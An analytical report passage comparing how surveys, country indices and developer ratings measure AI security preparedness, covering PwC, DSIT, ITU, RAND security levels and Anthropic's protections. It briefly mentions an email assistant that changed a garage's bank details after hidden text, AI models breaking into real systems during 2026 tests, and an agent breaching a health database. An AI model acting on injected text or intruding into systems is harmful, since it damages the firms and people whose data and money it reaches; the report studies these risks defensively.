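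PwC's most quoted finding about AI is a ranking of each company's weakest areas, not a measure of how weak they are. Suppose a company is bad at everything. Its security chief might list ransomware, cloud services, suppliers, phishing and old software as the five worst problems and leave out AI. A company that is good at everything but slightly less good at AI would list AI, so only the better-prepared company would be among the 50% that PwC reports as naming AI.

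The ranking is also hard to compare with earlier ones. PwC's *New world, new rules*, the previous year's report, asked security leaders "which of these cyber threats is your organisation least prepared to address?" They picked three from a list of 12 that did not include attacks on AI systems, and cloud threats came first. PwC says the protection of AI systems has "become" the most significant gap in 2026, but the change may be partly or wholly due to the addition of an AI option.

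The number of threats each person could choose also seems to have changed. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* reports that the 2026 figure counts threats in each person's top five. People choosing three threats at random from 12 would pick each one 25% of the time. If the 2026 list had 13 threats, people choosing five at random would pick each one 38% of the time. The share choosing cloud threats rose from 33% in the earlier survey to 40% in the later one, but on that assumption it went from 8 points above the random rate to about 2 points above it.

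Attacks on AI systems, at 50%, are still clearly above that rate, so the ranking is decent evidence that security leaders at big companies see AI as a relative weakness. Only security leaders answered the question, so the ranking is based on fewer people than the headline suggests. In the previous year they made up 1,740 of PwC's 3,887 respondents. If the proportion was similar in 2026, about 880 people put attacks on AI in their top five. PwC's country editions have even fewer respondents. The Indian one has 99 in all, according to CIOL's *PwC*.

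Press reports can change a survey's findings. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, wrote that 52% of respondents regard adversarial AI attacks as the biggest gap in preparedness. PwC's 52% figure for adversarial attacks (evasion) comes from a separate question about "AI-enabled" attacks, and it is the share of security and risk leaders who put such attacks in their top five, not first. Botnets run by AI got 53% and data poisoning 52%. If the list had ten entries, choosing five at random would give each about 50%, so the answers might show almost no preference. The question also ranks attacks on AI together with attacks made using AI.

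A single answer option could also account for a good part of the gap. The Forum published only yes and no answers. DSIT also let businesses say that they had no AI security practices but might introduce them within 12 months, and 38% chose this. Someone with half-formed plans who has to choose between yes and no may well choose yes. If all 38% had done so, DSIT's figure would have been 62%, close to the Forum's 64%, though this match is probably a coincidence because the two surveys differ in so many other ways. DSIT's summary describes the 38% as "planning" to introduce practices, but they agreed only that they "may" do so.

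The questions also cover different things. The Forum asked whether firms check a tool before using it, while DSIT asked about practices specific to AI. A company that puts all new software through one general review could truthfully answer yes to the Forum and no to DSIT. Aldermoor could have answered yes to the Forum in March, even though nobody had reviewed its email assistant because it cost so little.

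### Who speaks for the company

Respondents' jobs affect their answers, even within one survey. In PwC's survey, security leaders as a group rank quantum computers, which could break today's encryption, seventh among the threats their organisations are least prepared for. Chief information security officers (CISOs) rank them fourth among their concerns. The companies are presumably similar, so the difference probably reflects what each kind of manager reads and worries about.

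The World Economic Forum's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026) reports a survey of 804 people. Chief information security officers (CISOs) were the largest group, with 316 respondents, and there were also 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. The remaining 260 included academics and people from public bodies and civil society, so the results do not describe companies alone. An organisation with a CISO has already decided to spend money on security, so it is not typical of organisations in general. In DSIT's survey, only 3% of the people who answered for micro businesses had a specialist IT job, while 22% were chief executives and 16% were owners.

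CISOs may not be the best people to ask about AI, either. In PwC's survey of chief executives and security and risk leaders, only 17% placed responsibility for AI risk with the CISO or the security function, while 29% placed it with the technology function and 26% with a dedicated AI leader or team. A third of the companies had appointed someone to a dedicated AI role, so in at least 7% of companies that person was not accountable for AI risk. Companies have not settled who should be responsible, and many CISOs who answer a survey on AI security are therefore describing controls that someone else runs.

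The 2026 European poll by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, surveyed people who work in fields such as audit, risk and security. An auditor may know that a policy has never been followed when the chief executive believes that it has. Different results from this poll and one of chief executives could therefore reflect the respondents' jobs rather than differences between their firms.

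Even the people most responsible for a firm's cyber security often don't know basic facts about it. DSIT surveyed the people whom businesses had named for this role, and 22% could not say whether their business had any insurance against cyber attacks, while 18% did not know whether it held one of three common security certificates. Questions about the risks of AI are harder to answer, because insurance and certificates are documented.

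### A random draw and an invited panel

The research company Ipsos, which runs the UK survey for the government, drew businesses at random from a commercial database, within bands of size, sector and region. Interviewers rang each business at least seven times unless they got an interview, a refusal or a reason to exclude it. They did nearly all the business interviews by telephone, which helps to reach firms that would ignore an online form. Before the survey, Ipsos tested the new questions on eight organisations by asking how they understood them. As a result, it added answer options to the question about AI security and dropped a question about using AI for defence.

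Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses from 29,240 records, a response rate of 7%, or 13% after adjusting for non-working numbers and ineligible firms. The adjusted rate was 27% before the pandemic. DSIT warns that respondents may give answers that make their organisation look good, and that firms that have had a serious incident may be less willing to talk, though it has no direct evidence of either.

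A random draw makes these weaknesses at least partly measurable. Ipsos knows whom it invited, so it can calculate how many refused, compare those who answered with the whole population by size, sector and region, and put a meaningful margin of error on each result. The World Economic Forum screened its participants for suitability, which cut 873 responses to 804, but screening does not show how many suitable people never answered. The Forum thanks bodies such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance for contributing to its survey. If these bodies passed the questionnaire to their members, it went to people with an above-average interest in security.

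A large sample doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to respond. If PwC's 3,934 leaders were a random sample, a result of 50% among all of them would be accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. But suppose that 24% of firms have AI security practices and that those firms are twice as likely to answer a survey on the subject. The survey will then report about 39%, whether it gets 800 responses or 80,000. For this bias alone to turn 24% into the Forum's 64%, firms with practices would have to be between five and six times as likely to respond. That seems too large a difference, which suggests that company size and survey wording also contribute to the gap.

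The same arithmetic applies to DSIT's 7% response rate. Random sampling protects against the organisers choosing firms that suit them, but it can't ensure that the chosen firms respond. If well-defended firms are more likely to respond, the 24% is too high.

The Forum's figure rose 27 points in a year, from 37% in 2025 to 64%. That is too large to be chance with samples of this kind, and many organisations bought AI tools in 2025 and so had a reason to start checking them. But unless the same organisations answered both times, some of the rise could come from a change in who took part. DSIT's survey can't yet show a trend because it first asked about AI in 2025/2026. If DSIT repeats the questions unchanged, its next survey will give the first reliable trend for the UK.

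The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, reviewed the British survey for the first time in March 2026, a month before the first AI results came out. In *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), the regulator judged the statistics clear and insightful and found that the team understood what users need. Its main criticism was that the publication explains uncertainty in an overly complex way. It recommended stating margins of error plainly and showing the size of each population beside the sample size, and it asked DSIT to look for ways to shorten the main report. DSIT expects to act on most of the advice the following year.

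That advice applies to the AI results. DSIT gives a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points either way for a result near 30% from all businesses, but the 24% comes from under a third of the sample. If the usable sample shrinks in proportion, the margin is about four points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 20% and 28%. The share of all businesses with such practices would be roughly 6% to 9%. These ranges allow only for chance, not for the businesses that declined to answer.

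### What respondents report and what a scan finds

These surveys rely on what firms report about themselves. Answers to DSIT's questions about Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, give some idea of how much goes unchecked. About 24% of businesses report having technical controls in all five areas the certificate covers, but only 5% say they hold it and 2% say they hold the stricter version, for which an outside assessor tests the systems.

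The difference doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, because a business can have sound controls and see no reason to pay for a certificate. DSIT thinks some firms are in this position. One manufacturer told interviewers that the old software on its machines would not meet the standard. But for most of the 24%, the only evidence is the respondent's own answer.

A firm can also have a process for assessing software and ignore the result. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told Ipsos that, before adopting a new customer database, it had pointed out that the product did not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), but it adopted the product anyway. That business could still have answered yes if a survey asked whether it assessed software before using it.

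Security companies can scan their customers' systems instead of relying on survey answers. Orca Security, which sells a tool that looks for weaknesses in cloud accounts, based its *2024 State of AI Security Report* on such scans. The report found that 62% of organisations had deployed at least one AI software package with a known vulnerability. Among those using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building machine-learning models, 98% had kept the default setting that gives users full administrative control of the machines on which they write and test code. Few security chiefs would mention this setting in a survey, because nobody at their company chose it.

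This evidence has its own bias. Orca profits when companies worry about weaknesses that its product finds, and it chose which weaknesses to count. Its data come from its customers, who care enough about cloud security to buy a scanner and whose AI systems run in the cloud. The scans also date from 2024, so they illustrate the method better than they show the state of firms in late 2026. A known vulnerability does not mean that a break-in has occurred, and many such flaws are minor or sit in a part of the software that no outsider can reach.

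Orca's figures count companies that have at least one AI package with a known flaw, which also makes large firms look worse than equally careful small ones. If each package has a 10% chance of containing a known flaw, a company with five packages has a 41% chance of having at least one flawed package, and a company with 50 has a chance of more than 99%. In questionnaires, bigger companies look better because they have more policies and more people to write them. Part of the contrast between what companies report and what scanners find therefore comes from counting in two different ways.

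None of the five surveys used both a questionnaire and a scan on the same firms and compared the results control by control, which would be a fairer test. If a hundred companies said that they limit what their AI systems can reach, an inspector could count how many had set those limits. That would give an error rate for one question, which an analyst could use to correct the answers of similar firms that nobody had inspected.

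Even then, each method would miss some systems. A scan of Aldermoor's own cloud accounts would cover the software around its claims assistant, but not the email assistant that changed the garage's bank details, because that ran on Pellworth's servers. The security chief did not know to mention the email assistant either.

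## How are countries scored on preparedness?

Researchers who compare countries mostly read what governments and companies have published, such as laws, guidance, incident notices and exercise reports, and turn it into tiers or counts. Because anyone can read the same documents, the results don't vary with which employee answers a questionnaire, but they do depend on what each country has put in writing and made public.

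The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies this method to 24 countries. The Conference is a Beijing-based body that brings together governments, companies and researchers on internet policy. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the Conference, and contributors included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and the Cloud Security Alliance. The report says its results should not be treated as a ranking or judgement of any country's capacity. It scores China and Britain, where the two leads work, but it prints every scoring rule, so readers can check how it scored them.

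The assessors divide readiness into six dimensions, 22 indicators and 130 facts that are either true of a country or not, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. For each fact they looked for evidence, mainly in official documents, and recorded each source's publisher, title, date and web address. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026. Actions such as investigations and exercises count if they took place between January 2024 and that date. Each indicator has a rule that turns its facts into a tier of S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. The assessors start at S and work down until the country meets a tier's conditions.

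The assessors describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Countries reached those tiers in 51% of cases under institutions and organisation, 44% under monitoring and response, 41% under international coordination, 36% under verification and compliance, 34% under technical safety and 27% under accountability, which covers AI agents, suppliers and open models. The assessors used no weights and gave countries no overall scores. This avoids the problem Aldermoor's board would have had, where changing the weights on four categories could put the insurer ahead of or behind its rival Thornleigh.

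### The indicators that concern security

The assessment covers the governance of frontier AI (the most capable models and the agents and robots built on them), a much broader subject than security. A country can gain credit for an AI ethics code, training for civil servants or a public literacy programme. Five of the 22 indicators relate most closely to preventing, containing and recovering from attacks.

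| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | What tier A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a formal duty to report AI incidents, and a published record of a specific case |
| Deployment controls | 5 of 24 | Power to suspend or withdraw a system, a real case of using it, and either a licensing or filing rule or required safeguards with published pre-release records |
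| Data, supply chain and open-source software | 5 of 24 | Rules on training data, action or guidance from the data-protection authority, an investigation, and rules on either suppliers or open models |
| Cross-border sharing and exercises | 7 of 24 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus an information-sharing agreement or joint guidance |
| Emergency response | 10 of 24 | An emergency plan that covers AI, an exercise or real response, and a record of coordination, review or recovery |

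The report gives only "around 40%" for emergency response, but its other totals imply ten countries. The three indicators in that dimension produced 72 tier ratings, and 44% of those is about 32. The other two indicators account for 16 and 6 of the 32, which leaves ten for emergency response.

Countries reached the top two tiers in 33 of 120 cases (28%) on these five indicators, compared with about 39% across all 22. Security therefore looks weaker than AI governance in general, but the size of the gap depends on which indicators count as security. Including risk monitoring, where 16 countries reached the top tiers, raises the share to 34%. The order of the indicators is more informative than the size of the gap. Two-thirds of the countries have stable arrangements for spotting AI risks, fewer than half for responding to an incident, and a quarter for collecting reports of incidents.

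The indicator names can be misleading. The supply-chain indicator is based on five facts, only one of which is a security requirement for suppliers. A country can reach tier A without that requirement if it has guidance on open models and has investigated a misuse of training data. A country with strict security rules for AI suppliers but no rules on training data can't rise above tier C. The five countries in the top tiers may therefore have done more about privacy than about tampered models.

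To reach tier A for deployment controls, a country's regulator must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models seems to qualify, although it lasted only 18 days. A country whose regulator has the same power but has had no reason to use it can't score above tier B.

The assessors also ignore general cybersecurity rules, counting a law, channel or obligation only if it mentions AI or addresses it specifically. This keeps the assessment focused on AI but leaves out much of what protects a country. Singapore's containment of the UNC3886 intruders would not count under emergency response because the intrusion was not an AI incident. A duty to patch internet-facing servers would not count either, though it would have helped the Langflow victim more than most AI laws.

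### How a country earns its tier for incident reporting

A country reaches tier B on incident reporting if it has any one of an official reporting channel, a formal duty to report or a formal arrangement for sharing reports. Tier A requires both the channel and the duty, along with a published record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific incident. Tier S requires all of this plus formal arrangements for sharing reports, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents that appear in public databases.

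| Fact | Harland | Medora | Tolvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official channel for AI incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal duty to report them | No | Yes | No |
| Near misses covered | Yes | No | No |
| Arrangements for sharing reports | Yes | No | No |
| Published record of handling a case | Yes, hundreds | Yes, one | No |
| Official response to incidents in public databases | Yes | No | No |
| **Tier** | **B** | **A** | **B** |

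Harland has a busy reporting channel, to which firms send reports voluntarily, and officials warn other firms and publish what they learn. It satisfies five of the six facts but can't rise above tier B, because both higher tiers require a duty to report. Tolvia is also in tier B, although nobody has used its channel. Medora is in tier A, with a reporting law, a web form and one published case. If Harland passed a reporting law, it would move from B to S even if firms filed no more reports than they do now.

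The emphasis on a duty is defensible. Voluntary channels miss the firms with most to hide, and the Australian public did not learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a health database until about three months after it happened. The scoring rule also requires more than a law, since Medora needed a real case as well, and the assessors say that adopting a rule is not the same as carrying it out. Putting Harland and Tolvia in the same tier is harder to defend, because the difference between them is the one that matters most to a firm waiting for a warning. The scoring rule also gives one published case since 2024 as much credit as hundreds.

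Some governments deliberately avoid penalties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes India's plan for a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. An expert committee on AI in Indian finance also recommended a tolerant approach, to encourage firms to report early. The scoring rule would keep a government at tier B if it relied only on such a design, with no duty to report, even though that design might bring in more reports.

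### What ITU's cybersecurity index measures

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, publishes a separate index for general cybersecurity. The latest is the fifth edition, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024). According to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), governments have from August to December 2026 to answer the next questionnaire, and the results should follow in late 2027.

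The fifth edition of the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) Global Cybersecurity Index scores 194 countries on their commitment to cybersecurity under five headings: law, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and cooperation. Governments answer 83 questions with yes, partial or no and attach evidence such as links, documents or photographs. ITU staff check the evidence and send the results back for the government to approve or dispute. If a government doesn't take part, ITU fills in the answers from public sources and asks the country to review them.

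Each heading is worth 20 points. About 140 experts weighted the questions within the headings by dividing a fixed number of points among them, and ITU averaged their choices. Countries with at least 95 points are in the top tier, and the other tiers begin at 85, 55, 20 and 0. The average score was 65.7. Because the points are added together, a country with full marks under four headings and a quarter of the marks for technical measures scores 85 and is in the second tier.

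ITU states that the index does not measure the quality or impact of what countries do. ITU found active incident response teams in 139 countries, but a national team can exist and still struggle. When it released the results, ITU reported a "cybercapacity gap" in skills, staffing, equipment and funding in many countries, across all regions.

The report describes AI as part of the changing background, and none of its five headings or headline statistics concerns AI. Governments also gave their answers in 2023 and 2024, before a model had broken through AISI's simulated company networks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a country could handle a hijacked AI agent. It is better evidence about ordinary defences, which the 24-country assessment leaves out and which matter against attackers who use AI to exploit unpatched software. A country with an excellent national response team but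 no plan, exercise or case that mentions AI could be in ITU's top tier and still get a D for emergency response in the 24-country assessment.

ITU dropped its rankings in this edition, partly because the differences between countries can be smaller than the errors in their scores. The e-Governance Academy (eGA), an Estonian organisation that runs a separate cybersecurity index, still ranks countries by ITU's published scores. eGA acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that ITU doesn't endorse these rankings.

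Someone could also rank the countries in the 24-country assessment, whatever guidance it gives, but the order would depend on the method. Suppose one country has 11 A's and 11 D's and another has 22 B's. The first ranks higher if the method counts A's. If an A is worth three points, a B two and a D nothing, the second ranks higher, with 44 points to 33.

### Counting provisions in twenty jurisdictions

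Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions in laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, which are smaller units than either index uses. They covered twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most capable models but matter as markets or rule-makers. Thirteen are also among the World Internet Conference's 24 countries. The researchers looked for provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) in four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

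The mapping does not score countries or sort them into tiers. Its main advantage is that it records who has to do what, and how binding each obligation is. The researchers recorded an absence only after completing a fixed search of a jurisdiction's official sources. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

It covers AI security only marginally. Twenty-one of the risk-assessment provisions mention cyber risks, as many as mention fundamental rights. Of the 97 provisions written for a particular sector, five concern cybersecurity, and all five are French. None of the 127 prohibitions bans an offensive hacking capability. Singapore's testing guidance covers resistance to prompt injection, but it isn't binding. The provision that would have helped Aldermoor most comes from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, whose guidance calls for qualified outsiders to review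 the cybersecurity of financial firms' AI suppliers every year. Such a review might have shown how Pellworth's email assistant treated hidden text.

| | What it counts | Who supplies the evidence | Does AI security appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | 130 facts about AI governance in each of 24 countries, turned into 22 tiers | Researchers, from public sources | In about five of the 22 indicators |
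| ITU | Answers to 83 questions about general cybersecurity in 194 countries, added into one score | Governments, with checks by ITU | As background |
| Schwab and colleagues | 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, with no score | Researchers, from official texts, with checks by outside experts | In some provisions, mostly as one risk among several |

Schwab and colleagues set a stricter test for incident reporting than the tier rule does. They argue that a reporting duty is enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due and what happens if no one reports. Medora's law could omit the deadline and the consequence and still earn tier A. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions in the mapping state both, two in EU law and one covering AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding duty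 in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

The two studies can also describe the same country differently. The World Internet Conference's assessors credit France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations, so one law can count towards all three countries' tiers. In the mapping, France and Germany have no national reporting duty, because theirs comes from the EU. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would give a reader different impressions of how Germany compares with Japan.

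Both studies conclude that incident reporting is one of the weakest areas, despite using different definitions and partly different sets of countries. The low count of six countries is therefore probably not just a product of the tier rule. But both studies rely on what governments have written, so their agreement can't confirm how many incidents go unreported.

### Practice that leaves no document

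Documents take relatively little work to compare. The 24-country assessment needed 3,120 yes-or-no findings, all from public sources. Five researchers did the searching and coding for the twenty-jurisdiction mapping in under eight weeks, while ITU's next edition will take about a year and a half from invitation to results. Critics can also look up a law for themselves, which they can't do with what a security chief told an interviewer. Checking the World Internet Conference's scores is laborious, though, because it published its rules without listing the documents behind each country's tiers.

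One weakness is that a document's force depends on the country. Schwab and colleagues found no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, but an expert there told them that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's model case was guidance on screening telecoms suppliers for national security, which didn't name its target because everyone understood who it was. Financial regulators elsewhere have similar influence over the firms they license. Under the tier rule for incident reporting, "formal rules" can create the required duty, so the tier of a country like Japan may depend on whether an assessor counts guidance as a formal rule. This is a question of measurement equivalence, which is whether a score means the same thing in each country.

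Countries also lose credit for measures they keep secret. An assessor working from public sources can see the American order on early access to new models, but not the classified tests or the unpublished scheme behind it. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security because an assessor cannot tell an unpublished rule from no rule. The World Internet Conference's report also leaves out military uses, though the stated reason is research focus.

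Rewarding countries for publishing test results and incident reports need not bias their scores, because disclosing these is part of preparedness. Singapore had to rely on others' published evaluations of Mythos, so a country that publishes such information helps protect its neighbours. Rewarding publication can bias scores when the indicator is a plan to isolate a power grid, because a government may have good reason to keep the details from attackers.

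Countries also have to show that they have dealt with an incident. An exercise can substitute for a real incident in emergency response but not in incident reporting. A country with few AI systems and no incidents therefore can't score above tier B on incident reporting, however good its channel is.

The World Internet Conference's assessors anticipate much of this. They explain that a "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they list, and that an arrangement may still exist. They also limit their conclusions to the 24 countries and present the tiers as a way to find weaknesses and set priorities. These caveats work well for a government reading its own results, because its officials know which plans they have kept private, but they are less useful to other readers. The report's summary also drops the caveat about evidence when it states that fewer than 30% of the countries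 "have established" stable arrangements for incident reporting, because it counts countries where the assessors found no documents as having no such arrangements.

### Rich countries and the rest

The assessment compares countries by income, with 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries, and a combined group of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. High-income countries did best overall, with stronger rules, safety research, testing and specialist bodies. The other two groups scored about the same as each other, well below the high-income group. The upper-middle-income countries were weak on accountability and international coordination, while the combined group was weakest on technical safety and accountability.

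The gap between rich countries and the others is probably real, since testing models takes money and scarce specialists. But richer governments may also publish more, on better-organised websites, which could exaggerate the gap. Suppose every country in two groups meets the tier A requirements for incident reporting: a channel, a duty and a published case. If researchers find each document 90% of the time in the first group, they will find all three for about 73% of its countries. If they find each one 70% of the time in the second group, they will find all three for only 34%. The first group would appear twice as well prepared, although the two are equally prepared.

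Nobody has measured the real rates. The assessors chose countries partly because public information about them was available, which should reduce the problem within the sample but makes the sample less typical of poorer countries. Averages for the group of three are not very informative in any case, because each country makes up a third of the result and India's tiers may have little in common with Ethiopia's.

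GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) covers much of what documents miss. The GCSCC, the University of Oxford's centre for research on national cybersecurity capacity, developed the metric over two years with more than 200 experts and trials in three countries. All 59 indicators concern AI and cybersecurity, including attacks made with AI, attacks on AI systems and the use of AI for defence. Three cover defence and intelligence agencies, which the World Internet Conference's report and the twenty-jurisdiction mapping leave out. Eight cover organisations' practices, including whether they check the AI products they buy and look for tools that staff use without approval.

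The centre has published the indicators without country results, and applying them would be slow. No one can judge from desk research whether a country's incident responders have the resources they need, and two teams could reach different answers after talking to different officials. But researchers can't learn from laws or strategy documents whether a country's insurers know about email assistants like Aldermoor's.

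## How is security compared at the companies that build the most capable models?

Country assessments contain little information about the few companies that build the most capable models, and maturity models for ordinary firms suit these companies badly. A thief who copies a developer's weights can use the model against anyone, without the developer's filters and monitoring. The thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

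Developers also have to stop their own models from attacking others. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real systems during tests, though none of the models had been stolen. RAND's security levels, the best-known measure of security at these companies, cover only model theft.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each of five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection a company needs against one of these classes.

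| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of controls that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
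| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

A company at one level must also have the controls of every lower level. The Cloud Security Alliance's levels describe how systematic a company's practices are, whereas a RAND level is a claim about which attackers the company could stop.

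Limiting how fast data can leave works because model weights are large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware allows only 10 megabytes a second, the copy takes more than two days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this control, and some thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

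Strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a company guards its main copy of the weights well but an engineer leaves a second copy on an ordinary server, a thief will take the second copy. Some maturity models average scores across categories, which would hide the gap.

RAND offers its lists of controls as information for security teams, not as a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Many government specialists told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A lack of public reports of stolen weights would therefore be weak evidence that no theft has happened.

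RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A first draft of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

### What developers say about their own level

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes more about its security than most of its rivals. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 has a similar name to RAND's SL3, but the two treat insiders differently. RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders. Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard that same month to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026).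 The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the company's later position. Anthropic expects its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together unknown software flaws. It says no leading developer meets the standard needed to stop those attackers. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own security, but its claim about rivals is an informed guess because it can't inspect their systems.

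Anthropic recommends a higher level of security for the industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version of the policy recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. A summary of the company's explanation says that Anthropic might be unable to meet its higher levels alone, and quotes RAND's phrase "currently not possible" about defending against states. RAND used that phrase only for SL5, and expects SL4 to stop most ordinary state operations.

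The company also sets and grades its own targets. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The first phase of a trial of how its work would run on isolated networks was due to finish by 15 May 2026, but the company moved the date to 30 September to free staff for those improvements. In October it judged the trial broadly successful, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls described in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). The company commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". RAND defines a security level as that kind of assurance.

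A company's exposure can also change while its security label stays the same. In April 2026, when ASL-3 had been in force for almost a year, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

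### Grades from public documents

Comparisons of several developers have to rely mainly on outside graders. The most prominent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven experts grade the areas they know, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averages their grades. One of them, Zeng Yi, also co-led the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries.

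| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
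| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this, so none of the 37 indicators measures it. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI therefore do not show which company's weights would be harder to steal.

The five companies that answered the survey also ranked in the top five. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but the survey also gives the panel more evidence in favour of those that do, and answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful, even though it found that the public messaging of Google DeepMind,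 OpenAI and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct.

The institute does not publish the individual experts' grades, so readers can't tell how much the panel disagreed. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is probably meaningless. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, before the main security incidents of the summer.

Some of these companies release the weights of certain models for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a public model has no value, so a ranking by weight security could compare only the models whose weights companies keep private.

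SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks developers' safety frameworks and whose indicators the institute borrows, has a similar problem because it works from what the companies have published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. These sources rarely show the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

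### What the incidents of 2026 add

In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that researchers at a security startup had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. The startup and Anthropic disagree about how serious it was. The case shows that attackers with far fewer resources than a state could get in through a supplier, a route on RAND's list. It would be evidence about how well the weights are protected only if the researchers had tried and failed to reach them.

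That month the authorities also arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Even if the accusation is true, a single arrest can't show how many other insiders have gone unnoticed, and it may be a sign of good detection. A hidden recorder would threaten the techniques behind a model rather than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets separate levels for protecting these techniques, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation, so a company could protect its weights at SL4 and still leak its methods.

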